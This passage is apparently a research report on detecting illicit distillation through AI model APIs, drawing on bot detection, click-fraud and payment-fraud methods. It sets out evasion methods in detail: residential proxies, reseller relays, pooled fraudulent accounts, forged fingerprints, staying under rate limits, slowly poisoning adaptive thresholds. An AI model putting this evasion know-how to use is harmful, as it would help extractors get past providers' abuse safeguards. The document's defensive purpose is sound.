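# Bot mitigation, anti-scraping and fraud analytics as precedents for detecting extraction through AI model APIs

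## The problem of API extraction and the three older fields that resemble it

API extraction means querying an AI model in bulk, through the interface that ordinary customers use, and training another model on the answers. Developers and governments also call it adversarial or illicit distillation. Since early 2026, American developers have accused several Chinese competitors of doing this, often through thousands of false accounts at once. The companies that serve the models want to find these customers early without cutting off people who are just heavy users.

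Detecting extraction through model APIs resembles three older problems. For more than twenty years, websites have tried to stop programs from copying their pages, advertising networks have tried to avoid charging for worthless clicks, and card companies have tried to block thieves who use other people's card numbers. All of them face an adversary who tries to look like a customer. Some of their methods should work for model APIs with little change, but others rely on an assumption about the customer that doesn't hold there.

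### How copying through an API works

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program make requests of another. With a model API, the customer's program sends a text prompt over the internet to the provider, the company that serves the model. The provider runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answer. The customer first opens an account, usually with an email address and a payment method, and receives an API key, a long secret string that accompanies every request so that the provider knows which account to bill. The bill depends on the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The technology does not prevent one person from opening several accounts or lending a key to someone else.

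Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the simplest version, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model, stores each prompt with its answer, and trains a weaker model to give the same answers. The choice of prompts determines which skills the weaker model picks up. The technique itself is legitimate. Large laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation.

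That last example comes from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report describes three further uses for a stronger model's answers. A developer can have the model clean training data, for instance by removing duplicates and faulty reasoning. It can have the model grade a weaker model's attempts at hard problems, and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Or it can try to extract the chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. Many American developers hide this working because it is such good training material. OpenAI tested its value by training the same base model either on exact reasoning traces or on the summaries and final answers that users can see, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.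 The versions trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

Extraction does not require breaking into the provider's systems. A model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, stay on the provider's machines. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, but CNAS points out that distillation bypasses those defences. The extractor uses only answers that the provider sends out willingly, often for money. Doing so does violate the terms of service and, in many of the disclosed cases, the rules about who may be a customer. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its model Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers has to pose as someone else. This helps detection, because a false identity leaves traces even when the prompts look innocent.

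### The campaigns that companies and agencies have disclosed

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on OpenAI's models by distillation, as The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

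The three campaigns operated differently. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of varied types, which made them harder to identify as one operation. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. All three bought access through commercial proxy services. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal.

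Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated that 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is high for a chat question but plausible for coding tasks with long files. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to refine its R1 model.

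Later disclosures gave larger figures. In an April memo, described in Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns. In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about operators it linked to Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that their campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic published a threat report in September. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives the report's totals as over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The DeepSeek total is about eighty times what Anthropic had attributed to the company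 in February. Some of the increase may be growth and some may be better detection, but the published numbers are not enough to separate the two.

The same month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Their routes included the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, services that offer many models through one interface, and "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that pass their customers' requests to a model through pooled accounts.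 The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

OpenAI's case of 30 September looks quite different. The company saw faint activity from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, an average of four each. By 28 July, when it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They were targeting the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators had broken no encryption and compromised no database. It tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether the rest belonged to the same operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the link. According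 to 凤凰网, OpenAI said in a further statement on 20 November that it was banning thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week.

All these figures come from the companies that say they were targeted or from the US government, which supports them. Anthropic named the kinds of evidence behind its February attributions (matching internet addresses, details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms) but did not publish the records. In July, after the US government accused Moonshot of building its flagship model on Anthropic's technology, the Chinese government rejected the charge and insisted that China's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's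 Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cited researchers outside government who were also sceptical. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some to the model's own technical innovations. In September, China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. Among the accused companies, Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in June.

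Some of the claims are better supported than others. There is fairly good evidence that large networks of false accounts exist and that somebody uses them for extraction, since two rival developers describe much the same pattern. It is harder to check from outside who ran a given network, and harder still to determine how much the resulting models gained. CNAS, which takes the threat very seriously, concedes that nobody has the data to measure that gain. Detection depends mostly on the best-supported claim, because a provider can close a network of accounts that plainly belong together without knowing which laboratory paid for it. The published totals cover only the traffic that somebody caught, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of extraction escapes detection.

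### Scraping, click fraud and payment fraud

Scraping is the automated copying of content from websites. It harms businesses whose online content is valuable, such as property portals, airlines that publish fares, and newspapers, which also pay for the computing that serves the scraper. The scraper may be a competitor, a price-comparison service, a data broker or, more recently, a company collecting text to train AI. The site's operator can observe each request's IP address and some technical traits of the browser, as well as the order and speed of the requests. Visitors often have no account and make no payment, so the operator knows little about them. Of the three older problems, scraping is the most similar to API extraction in what the attacker takes, because both involve copying a valuable collection piece by piece through requests that are individually harmless.

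Click fraud grew out of advertising that charges by the click or the view. The advertiser pays for attention that no potential buyer gave. A common form involves website owners who earn a share of ad revenue and use programs or hired people to click on the ads on their own sites. A business may also click on a rival's ads to use up its advertising budget. The advertising network, which filters the clicks, sees when and where each one happened, from what device, and sometimes whether a purchase followed. It cannot see whether the person was interested, which is what distinguishes a valid click from a fraudulent one.

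In payment fraud, a thief buys goods with a stolen card number or a hijacked account, and the shop or the bank bears the loss, depending on the card scheme's rules. The defender can see the amount, the shop, the delivery address, the device, and years of the card's earlier use. It also learns about many of its mistakes later, when cardholders dispute payments they don't recognize and the bank reverses them, which is called a chargeback. Model providers don't get this feedback, because no customer complains when a laboratory trains on Claude's answers.

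### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the signals a model provider can observe into four kinds: prompt, identity, network and behaviour. All except prompt signals have close counterparts in the older fields.

| Signal | Model API | Scraping defence | Click-fraud filtering | Payment fraud analytics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text of request and answer | Page address or search term | Which ad, on which page | Amount and type of goods |
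| Identity | API key, email, payment card, account age | Often nothing, sometimes a login | Website owner's account, visitor's cookie | Card, name, billing address |
| Network | Internet address, home or corporate line, fit with the stated country | The same | The same | The same, for online purchases |
| Behaviour | Volume, templates that recur across accounts, quick moves to new models | Speed and order of page views | Timing of clicks, later purchases | Spending habits of the card |

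Two decades of practice in the older fields have focused on identity, network and behaviour, which are also the signals an extractor can disguise most easily. According to CNAS's analysis, a transfer station replaces the customer's identity with purchased credentials, reroutes the traffic, and mixes the telltale behaviour into a flow of ordinary requests. It cannot hide the prompt, because the model has to process the prompt to answer it. The prompt is therefore the signal that survives best, but it is also the one on which the older fields offer the least guidance. A website operator learns almost nothing about a visitor's purpose from a page address, whereas a prompt can run to thousands of words.

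A single prompt is weak evidence of extraction. Anthropic gave an example, modelled on real traffic, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to reason completely and transparently. Any consultancy might write such a prompt. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To detect this, a provider needs to see both the prompts and the behaviour of the accounts sending them.

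A model's developer often cannot see all four signals. It has a nearly complete view of them when it serves the model through its own API. But when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. Amazon promises its customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. That promise appeals to honest businesses with confidential data, but it also means that when an operator spreads a campaign over several platforms, each platform sees only part of it.

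### Customers that are programs by design

Much of the defence against scraping starts with trying to determine whether a visitor is a human or a program. Site operators assume that their sites are meant for people and that a program posing as a person has something to hide. They use distorted-letter puzzles, check mouse movement and test whether a genuine browser is running the page to tell the two apart.

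A test for whether a client is human cannot separate honest customers from extractors on a model API, because the interface is built for programs and both would fail. Other classic warning signs of bots are also much less useful. A firm that uses a model to sort customer complaints every night sends thousands of nearly identical prompts from a data centre, at regular intervals and while most people are asleep. An academic group running a benchmark does the same. The provider therefore has to work out who is sending the traffic and what they want the answers for.

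Purpose is harder to establish, because the provider can't see how an answer is used after delivering it. The same paragraph can go into a report or a training set. As 林 recounts a case from Anthropic's September report, Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 requests from its own Kimi customers to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It returned Claude's answers to the customers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If that is accurate, the prompts came from people doing real work, including an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who was building an internal system. Someone reading those prompts would have seen ordinary customer requests, since the irregularity was that Moonshot was relaying them.

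Checking whether a user is a person or a program is still somewhat useful for subscriptions, which providers price for individual users. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare usage with the subscription type and to watch for new accounts that run at the maximum from the start. But coding assistants on these subscriptions now work unattended for hours, so heavy automated use is a weaker sign of abuse than it would be on a news site.

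A model provider has one advantage over most websites because nearly every API customer has an account, and most have a means of payment. This puts it closer to a card company, which cares mainly about whether the party behind a payment has a right to use the card, and little about whether a person or a program submitted it. Click fraud is the closest precedent for judging a customer's purpose, because a single click doesn't reveal intent and ad networks have had to judge it from patterns over many events.

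## Recognising the client by address, device and behaviour

Before a defender can judge a pattern across many requests, it has to work out which requests came from the same client and what kind of program sent them. Websites do this with fingerprints, which are sets of technical traits, such as the browser's version, installed fonts and supported encryption methods, that together identify a client or at least its type. A server first learns the network address, then reads the opening message of the encrypted connection, then the request headers. If the page runs a script in the browser, the site can also read details of the device and record how the visitor uses the mouse and keyboard.

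Commercial services usually merge these layers into one number. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, combines known fingerprints, JavaScript checks and machine learning into a single bot score, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0 without showing the visitor anything, and sites accept scores of 0.5 or higher by default. Silent scoring is now the norm. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) searched 350,174 landing pages of popular sites for four common bot defences and found at least one on 35,786 pages, 67% of which used reCAPTCHA v3.

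### Address and network

A client must send its request from a working IP address to receive the reply. Databases link each address to an approximate location and to the organisation that runs the network, which may be a home internet provider, a university or a data centre. Reputation services add a record of past abuse. A site can block the worst addresses or count a bad address as one part of a score. The client can still choose which network to use, and it can pay to route its requests through someone else's.

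Lists of individual bad addresses miss most bots. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits from 20 sellers of bot traffic and checked the source addresses against existing lists. A commercial address list covered only 15.86% of the traffic. Public lists of suspect networks covered 82.54%, but these lists name whole networks, which genuine users may share with the bots.

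Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ran 12 automated tools against test websites with different defences. Six of the tools were web agents, in which a language model operates a browser to carry out a task. Agents on the researchers' own computers used those computers' addresses, so their addresses did not reveal that a program was at work. Among the agents that ran in the cloud, ChatGPT Agent was easy to recognise, because 88% of its addresses belonged to data centres. Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use connected through 34 and 35 different networks, and at most 2% of their addresses appeared to belong to data centres. Both services route traffic through residential proxies, which are relays on home internet connections.

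Some defences rely on the address more than their users may realise. Cloudflare's free bot protection let through cURL, a download tool that identifies itself by name in its requests. The researchers found that the protection blocked only traffic from known data centres, and they ran their tests from a university.

### The encryption handshake

Most web traffic is encrypted using the TLS protocol. To set up the encryption, the client sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the TLS versions and ciphers (encryption methods) it supports, along with optional extensions. Different software builds this list differently, so Chrome, Firefox and a Python script each produce a recognisable one.

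In 2017 the software company Salesforce developed JA3, which uses a hash function to turn selected fields of the Client Hello into a short code. The same fields in the same order always give the same code. Clients then began to shuffle the fields to protect privacy, so a single program could produce many JA3 codes. *Helol Tunnel* (2026) explains that a newer method, JA4, is more stable because it sorts the fields before hashing them. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) notes that this helps particularly with programs that generate traffic automatically. A JA4 fingerprint begins with a readable part that includes the TLS version and the number of ciphers and extensions. Two shortened hashes follow, one of the cipher list and one of the extensions. The defender looks up the fingerprint in a table of known clients or feeds it to a classifier.

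The client's TLS library determines the fingerprint, so a scraper that changes its address or is labelled as Chrome still produces its library's handshake. In *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026) trained classifiers on JA4DB, a community collection of 227,404 records. Their better model correctly classified 98.63% of the test records. It caught 98% of the bad bots and wrongly flagged 336 of 29,037 benign records, a false positive rate of about 1.2%.

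These figures are probably too good. The researchers labelled a record as a bad bot if its "application" field contained the word "bot", and they also list that field among the model's inputs, so the model may have had part of the answer in its input. But the hash of the cipher list had the most influence on one of their two models, which suggests that the handshake does help identify bad bots.

Jarad and Bıçakcı note that JA4 can't distinguish a bot driving a real copy of Chrome from a person using Chrome, because both have the same handshake. Specialised software can also imitate that handshake without Chrome. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running locally often shared their most common JA4 code with Chrome used by a person, but ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool produced. A classifier using only JA4 identified the tool correctly 45.4% of the time.

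### Request headers

Once the connection is encrypted, the client sends its request with headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name and version (the User-Agent), the preferred language and the accepted file formats. Browsers send a characteristic set of headers in a consistent order, while a simple script often leaves some out. Jarad and Bıçakcı treat a missing language header as a strong sign of automation, because a person's browser normally sends one. Some fingerprints combine the presence, order and values of the headers into a code, much as JA4 does for the handshake.

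The client writes its own headers, so they are the easiest layer to forge. They are more useful when compared with other layers. If the User-Agent is for Chrome on an iPhone but the handshake comes from a Python library, one of the two is false.

A header can also carry proof of identity. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company's cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can check against a public key. This scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets websites recognise operators without guessing, but operators who want to stay anonymous can omit the signature.

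### Attributes read by a script

A script in the page can read details about the device from the browser, including screen size, number of processor cores, memory, time zone, fonts, plugins and touch support. FingerprintJS, a widely used open-source library, collects more than 30 such attributes. A detector gives them to a trained classifier or searches them for known signs of automation, such as the flag that standard automation tools set when a program is controlling the browser.

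Browser attributes were the most informative layer in tests by Fayolle and colleagues. They used 1,370 visits to train and test a classifier that identified whether each visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool. The visits excluded simple download tools such as cURL, which can't run scripts. The classifier was right 59.6% of the time with the IP layer alone, 80.6% with the IP and handshake layers together, 93.1% with browser attributes alone, and 99.3% with all layers. Some agents had very distinctive settings. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores.

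The human visits in that dataset came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, so the 99.3% is weak evidence of how often the method would misjudge the general public. Defences can also fail to use a recognisable fingerprint. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in the test when they ran on one particular model, although the researchers' classifier could identify them by their fingerprints. Modes advertised as stealthy often made the bot easier to detect, and one reported a browser permission setting that doesn't exist in the standard.

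All these attributes share a weakness because they come from code running on the visitor's machine. The site sends a script, and the browser runs it and sends back a report. Whoever owns the machine can read the script, modify the browser, or write the report without running the script. The server can't inspect the device, so it has to treat the report as an unverified claim, which security engineers call untrusted input. Encrypting the script doesn't solve the problem, because the browser must be able to decrypt it. Septryana (2026) summarises an analysis of the checks on ChatGPT's website, where the script arrived under two layers of encryption with the keys in the same data stream.

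The server can rely more on addresses, handshakes and arrival times, because it records them itself. A client can influence them only by sending its traffic differently.

Even genuine reports have a limit. A defence that admits ordinary people without bothering them has to trust signals they can produce, and Ousat and colleagues point out that attackers can acquire the same signals.

### Consistency checks

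A false report is still useful to the defender if it contradicts itself. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, and someone who changes one attribute often forgets to change another that depends on it. Consistency checks look for such contradictions between attributes of a single request or between requests the same device sent at different times.

*FP-Inconsistent*, the study that used bought traffic, is a thorough test of both. The hard part of most bot research is knowing for certain which requests come from bots. To solve this, Venugopalan and colleagues put up many versions of one website, each with a different random string in its address, and gave each seller of bot traffic its own version. The site ignored requests without a valid string, which kept search engines and stray visitors out of the data. The sellers advertised their visits as realistic, and their usual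 customers are website owners who want to inflate their advertising income. Between September and November 2023 the sellers sent 507,080 requests, and two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified each one.

| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the vendor advertised | 99% | 99.5% |
| Share of the bought requests it caught | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With added checks across time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
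| With added checks within one request | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With both kinds of check | 76.88% | 70.86% |

The advertised and measured figures don't strictly contradict each other. An advertised accuracy normally covers mixed traffic, most of it easy to judge, whereas every request in this experiment came from a seller who promised to get past detectors. A provider worried about well-funded extractors should plan with the lower numbers and expect them to vary by seller. DataDome missed 2.56% of one seller's requests and 97.12% of another's, and BotD missed every request from three sellers.

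The researchers then trained a model to predict each detector's verdict from the browser attributes alone. The model correctly predicted 97.71% of BotD's verdicts and 81.66% of DataDome's on requests it had not seen. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on data the client supplied.

Much of that data was false. iPhones have 12 possible screen resolutions, but the supposed iPhones in this traffic reported 83. Nine of the ten resolutions that most often got past DataDome don't exist on any iPhone. One seller had promised visitors from Europe, and 99.83% of its requests came from IP addresses in European time zones, but only 56% came from browsers with their clocks set to one.

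To turn such findings into rules, Venugopalan and colleagues first grouped the attributes by subject, such as the screen. Within each group, they paired attributes and counted how many different values of one occurred with each value of the other. A real iPhone supports exactly five simultaneous touches, so a long list of touch counts for "iPhone" was a sign of forgery. Starting with the longest lists, they picked out the impossible combinations and made each into a filter rule.

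The checks that compared visits over time used a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser and reads back on later visits. One rule flagged a device if it had four processor cores on one visit and six on a later one. Another flagged an address whose visitors kept changing time zone.

The added rules reduced the traffic that evaded DataDome by 48.11% and the traffic that evaded BotD by 44.95%. Nearly all of the reduction came from rules that detect contradictions within a single request. Checks that compare requests over time contributed about one percentage point on their own, and a bot can avoid those that use cookies by deleting its cookies. When the researchers derived the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the remaining 20%, detection fell by less than half a percentage point. But both sets of requests came from the same sellers in the same months,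 so the test doesn't show how long the rules would keep working once the sellers knew about them.

When the researchers gave students another version of the site, the rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of their 2,206 requests, or about 70. DataDome advertised a false positive rate of 0.01%. At 3.16%, a site with a million genuine visits a day would flag 31,600 of them. The researchers think the flagged students were experimenting with tools that change the User-Agent, and they suggest giving doubtful visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. The rules also flagged every request from the Tor browser, which hides its users' location, and some from Brave, which varies a few attributes to prevent tracking. Both browsers hide or change details about the user, much as bots do, and this can make genuine users look inconsistent.

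### Mouse, keyboard and browsing path

The last layer, behavioural biometrics, examines what the visitor does on the page. A script records when each key is pressed and released, how the pointer moves, and how far and fast the page scrolls. It computes features from these events, such as the average gap between keystrokes or the curvature of a mouse movement, and a classifier compares them with those of known people and programs. The client controls both its behaviour and the data the script reports.

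*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with 56 students. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website, and each agent completed 1,000 runs. The study rated classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers using browser attributes scored 0.82. Three of the agents could produce identical browser fingerprints on the same computer, which limited how well any classifier could do with those attributes. Classifiers using behaviour scored 0.999.

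None of the agents moved the pointer across the page; it jumped straight to the click location. Several pasted their text or filled in the field directly, and those that typed usually left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed far more slowly and less regularly. One agent also failed a consistency check between layers because it presented itself as a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut.

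The near-perfect score depended on the classifier having seen the task before. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the shopping and forum tasks and tested it on flight booking, its F1 score using behaviour alone dropped to 0.63. Adding browser attributes brought the score back to 0.97. They also tested the seven agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only one, an agent on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves.

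In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) asked how few behavioural features are enough. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common automation tool. Among detectors trained only to separate humans from bots, one classified 39.1% of these sessions as human, another 34.5%, a third 30%, and a fourth none. When the researchers retrained their models with "agent" as a third category, the models caught every agent.

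They then tested 9,401 combinations of up to five features. Two features were enough to catch all the agents: how often the mouse produced events, and how often a click followed a sudden jump of the pointer. It took five to separate people, bots and agents almost perfectly. Even agents that replayed recorded human mouse movements were caught, because Playwright generates clicks and scrolling differently from a physical mouse. The detectors recognised the automation tool, whichever language model was driving it.

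These results cover a narrow range of cases. The bots in the study were synthetic, the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, and all the agents used the same automation method. A program that controls the mouse through the operating system would not leave the same traces, and the researchers excluded that case. The agents in *FP-Agent* also weren't trying to avoid detection.

A site can also study a client's behaviour without a script, from the order of its page requests. *BOTracle* (Kadel, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage detector built for an online shop with about 40 million page visits a month. Simple rules first remove the obvious bots, such as those whose User-Agent names an automation library or whose visits come at exactly equal intervals. A neural network then classifies single requests by their technical traits. When its confidence is low, a second network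 examines the visitor's path through the site as a graph of pages, without using the address, User-Agent or other technical traits. A bot that visits every page level by level produces a different graph from a shopper looking for a particular product.

Kadel and colleagues report precision and recall of 98% or higher. But they had no independent record of which visitors were bots, and took their training labels from assumptions about how bots and people behave, so these figures partly measure agreement with those assumptions. Their more lasting argument is that a bot operator doesn't know what normal visits to a particular shop look like, and that a bot imitating them has to give up working quickly and for long periods.

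### Browsers, API calls and relays

When customers open accounts or use chat applications in a browser, a model provider can use all the layers above to recognise them. Most of those layers are unavailable when customers' programs call the API directly, without a browser. If the calls pass through a relay, such as one of the transfer stations that resell access, the provider receives the relay's traits instead of the customer's.

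| Signal | Sign-up page or chat app | Direct API call | API call through a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The customer's, or a proxy's | Usually a server's | The relay's |
| TLS handshake | The browser's | The client library's | The relay's |
| Headers | The browser's | The client library's | The relay's, or copies of the customer's |
| Device attributes | As the script reports them | None | None |
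| Mouse and keyboard | As the script reports them | None | None |
| Timing | Pages and messages | Requests on each account | Many customers' requests mixed together |

Providers already check browsers at the point of entry. According to Septryana, the check on ChatGPT's website reads about 55 properties. Some of them show whether the page's own application has loaded properly, which is harder to fake than a browser name. A separate component tracks 36 behavioural properties, including keystroke timing and pointer data. An extractor who needs thousands of accounts faces such checks repeatedly at sign-up, and a device that keeps returning under new names could stand out. But the extractor can also buy existing accounts, and the fingerprint from sign-up is then the seller's.

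A browser check can protect an API if only a web page is meant to call it. Hunt describes how his site Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their data has leaked, uses Cloudflare's invisible check this way. The browser passes the check and receives a token, the page attaches the token to its search request, and the server verifies it before answering. A model API can't demand such a token from its customers because their programs don't have a browser to pass the check.

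Direct API calls still contain some information about the client. minzique documented the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and found headers giving the client type and interface version. The client library adds the operating platform, processor architecture, runtime version, retry count and timeout. A provider could check these details for consistency. If the headers describe one runtime but the TLS handshake matches another, something between the customer and the provider has probably rewritten the request.

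Many honest companies also send their model traffic through a gateway, an intermediary service that keeps logs and controls spending. Claude Code contains code that recognises seven such gateways, as Amplifying found in source code that leaked in March 2026. *Inside Claude Code* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak. So a sign of an intermediary is a reason to look at the account more closely, but is too weak to justify closing the account.

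The client's description of itself is again untrusted input. alex000kim (2026) recounts that Anthropic threatened legal action against OpenCode, a rival coding tool, shortly before the leak. Third-party tools had been using Claude Code's internal interfaces to get the Opus model at subscription rates instead of paying by the token. Other software could evidently get access meant for the official client, and Anthropic used both legal and technical measures to stop it.

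A relay hides much of the remaining information about the client, because it opens its own connection to the provider and can send any headers. The provider may then be able to fingerprint the relay. A rare handshake and an unusual set of headers shared by hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts are decent evidence that one operator runs them. Shared use of the standard Python library is almost no evidence, since many honest customers use it too. None of the studies above measured traffic to a model API, so they don't show how often relay operators are careless enough to leave a rare fingerprint.

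Timing is the signal least affected by a relay, because the provider directly records when each request arrives. A relay can delay requests and spread them over more accounts, but an operator who slows them down gets less data from each account per day.

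## Rate limits and the detection of unusual volume

Every provider already counts requests, because it bills for them and its computing capacity is limited. These counts are also the easiest evidence of extraction to collect, and an operator cannot hide the total. A laboratory that wants ten million answers has to send ten million requests, though it can divide them among accounts and days.

### Limits on a single client

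Services commonly enforce rate limits with a token bucket. The tokens are permits to send a request, not the word fragments that models read. The server keeps a count of permits for each client and adds to it at a steady rate, for example one a second up to a maximum of 60. Each request uses one permit, and when none are left the server refuses the request or delays it until the next permit arrives. A client that has sent nothing for a minute can therefore send 60 requests at once, and after that one a second. In any period of t seconds it can send at most 60 + t requests, or 86,460 in a day.

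One request to a language model can take a thousand times as much computation as another, so a provider may limit text tokens as well as requests. Both limits prevent overload and share out capacity, but neither is much use for detecting extraction, because they have to leave room for the heaviest honest customers. Anyone attempting extraction who knows the limits can stay just below them.

Card companies use velocity rules, which count events that share some key, such as a card number, within a time window. A payment firm might decline a card after five purchases in ten minutes, or review any device that has tried more than three cards in a day. The rule about devices catches a thief who is testing a list of stolen numbers, even if he uses each card only once. A model provider could write similar rules with several keys (the limits here are only illustrations):

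| Key | Example of a rule | How an operator avoids it | Innocent customer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | More than 5,000 requests a day | Opens more accounts | A firm with a nightly batch job |
| Card | More than three accounts per card | Obtains more cards | A manager paying for a team |
| Device | More than three sign-ups per browser fingerprint | Alters the browser or buys existing accounts | Students using a library computer |
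| Address | More than ten sign-ups an hour | Uses residential proxies | A university behind one shared address |

Each additional key gives the operator one more thing to vary, but operators don't always vary it. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the American agencies' September advisory also describes multiple accounts with similar registration and payment details. A rule that counts accounts per card would detect such a campaign even if each account sent very little traffic.

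### Thresholds learned from normal traffic

In *Announcing API Abuse Detection*, Solomon and Vissers explain why Cloudflare found it difficult to choose rate-limit thresholds for ordinary web APIs. A distributed attack can stay below a fixed threshold, while a surge of legitimate traffic can exceed it. Cloudflare therefore developed a system that learns a separate threshold for each endpoint, which is an address where an API accepts one kind of request.

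The system first merges addresses that differ only in a customer's number, such as "login/237" and "login/415". It then estimates how often a client normally calls each endpoint. On a sports website, 150 requests a minute might be a reasonable limit for fetching the latest score, but 150 sudden attempts to reset a password would suggest that someone is trying to take over accounts. If everyone checks the score more often during the NBA Finals, the threshold should rise too, because the system looks for clients whose request rates are unusual compared with those of other clients.

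Cloudflare's system also learns the usual order of calls. In one test it grouped about 10,000 addresses into 60 types and estimated how likely each type was to follow another. This makes a client stand out if it reaches the "login successful" page without having logged in.

This design transfers only partly to a model API, where most customers send nearly everything to the same few endpoints and calls have no natural order. A provider would instead have to learn what is normal for each type of customer, such as a programmer with a subscription or a company that processes documents at night. Solomon and Vissers describe the design in a product announcement that gives no detection or error rates, so their post is not evidence of how well it works.

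A threshold also has to keep up with changes in honest customers' habits. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built monitors that compared the topics of each week's prompts with those of earlier weeks. Thresholds set once, on early data, later raised an alarm in 12% of weeks without any extraction, although Khilar had set them for 1%. Updating the thresholds regularly fixes this but lets an extraction campaign influence them. When a simulated campaign grew slowly through the eight weeks used for calibration, every monitor's detection rate fell sharply, in two cases to near zero. A volume threshold that adapts to recent traffic has the same weakness, since someone running a campaign can gradually make heavy use look normal.

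### Small increases that persist

A fixed limit judges each day separately, so an account that sends slightly too much every day may not exceed it for a long time. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, carries the excess over from one day to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

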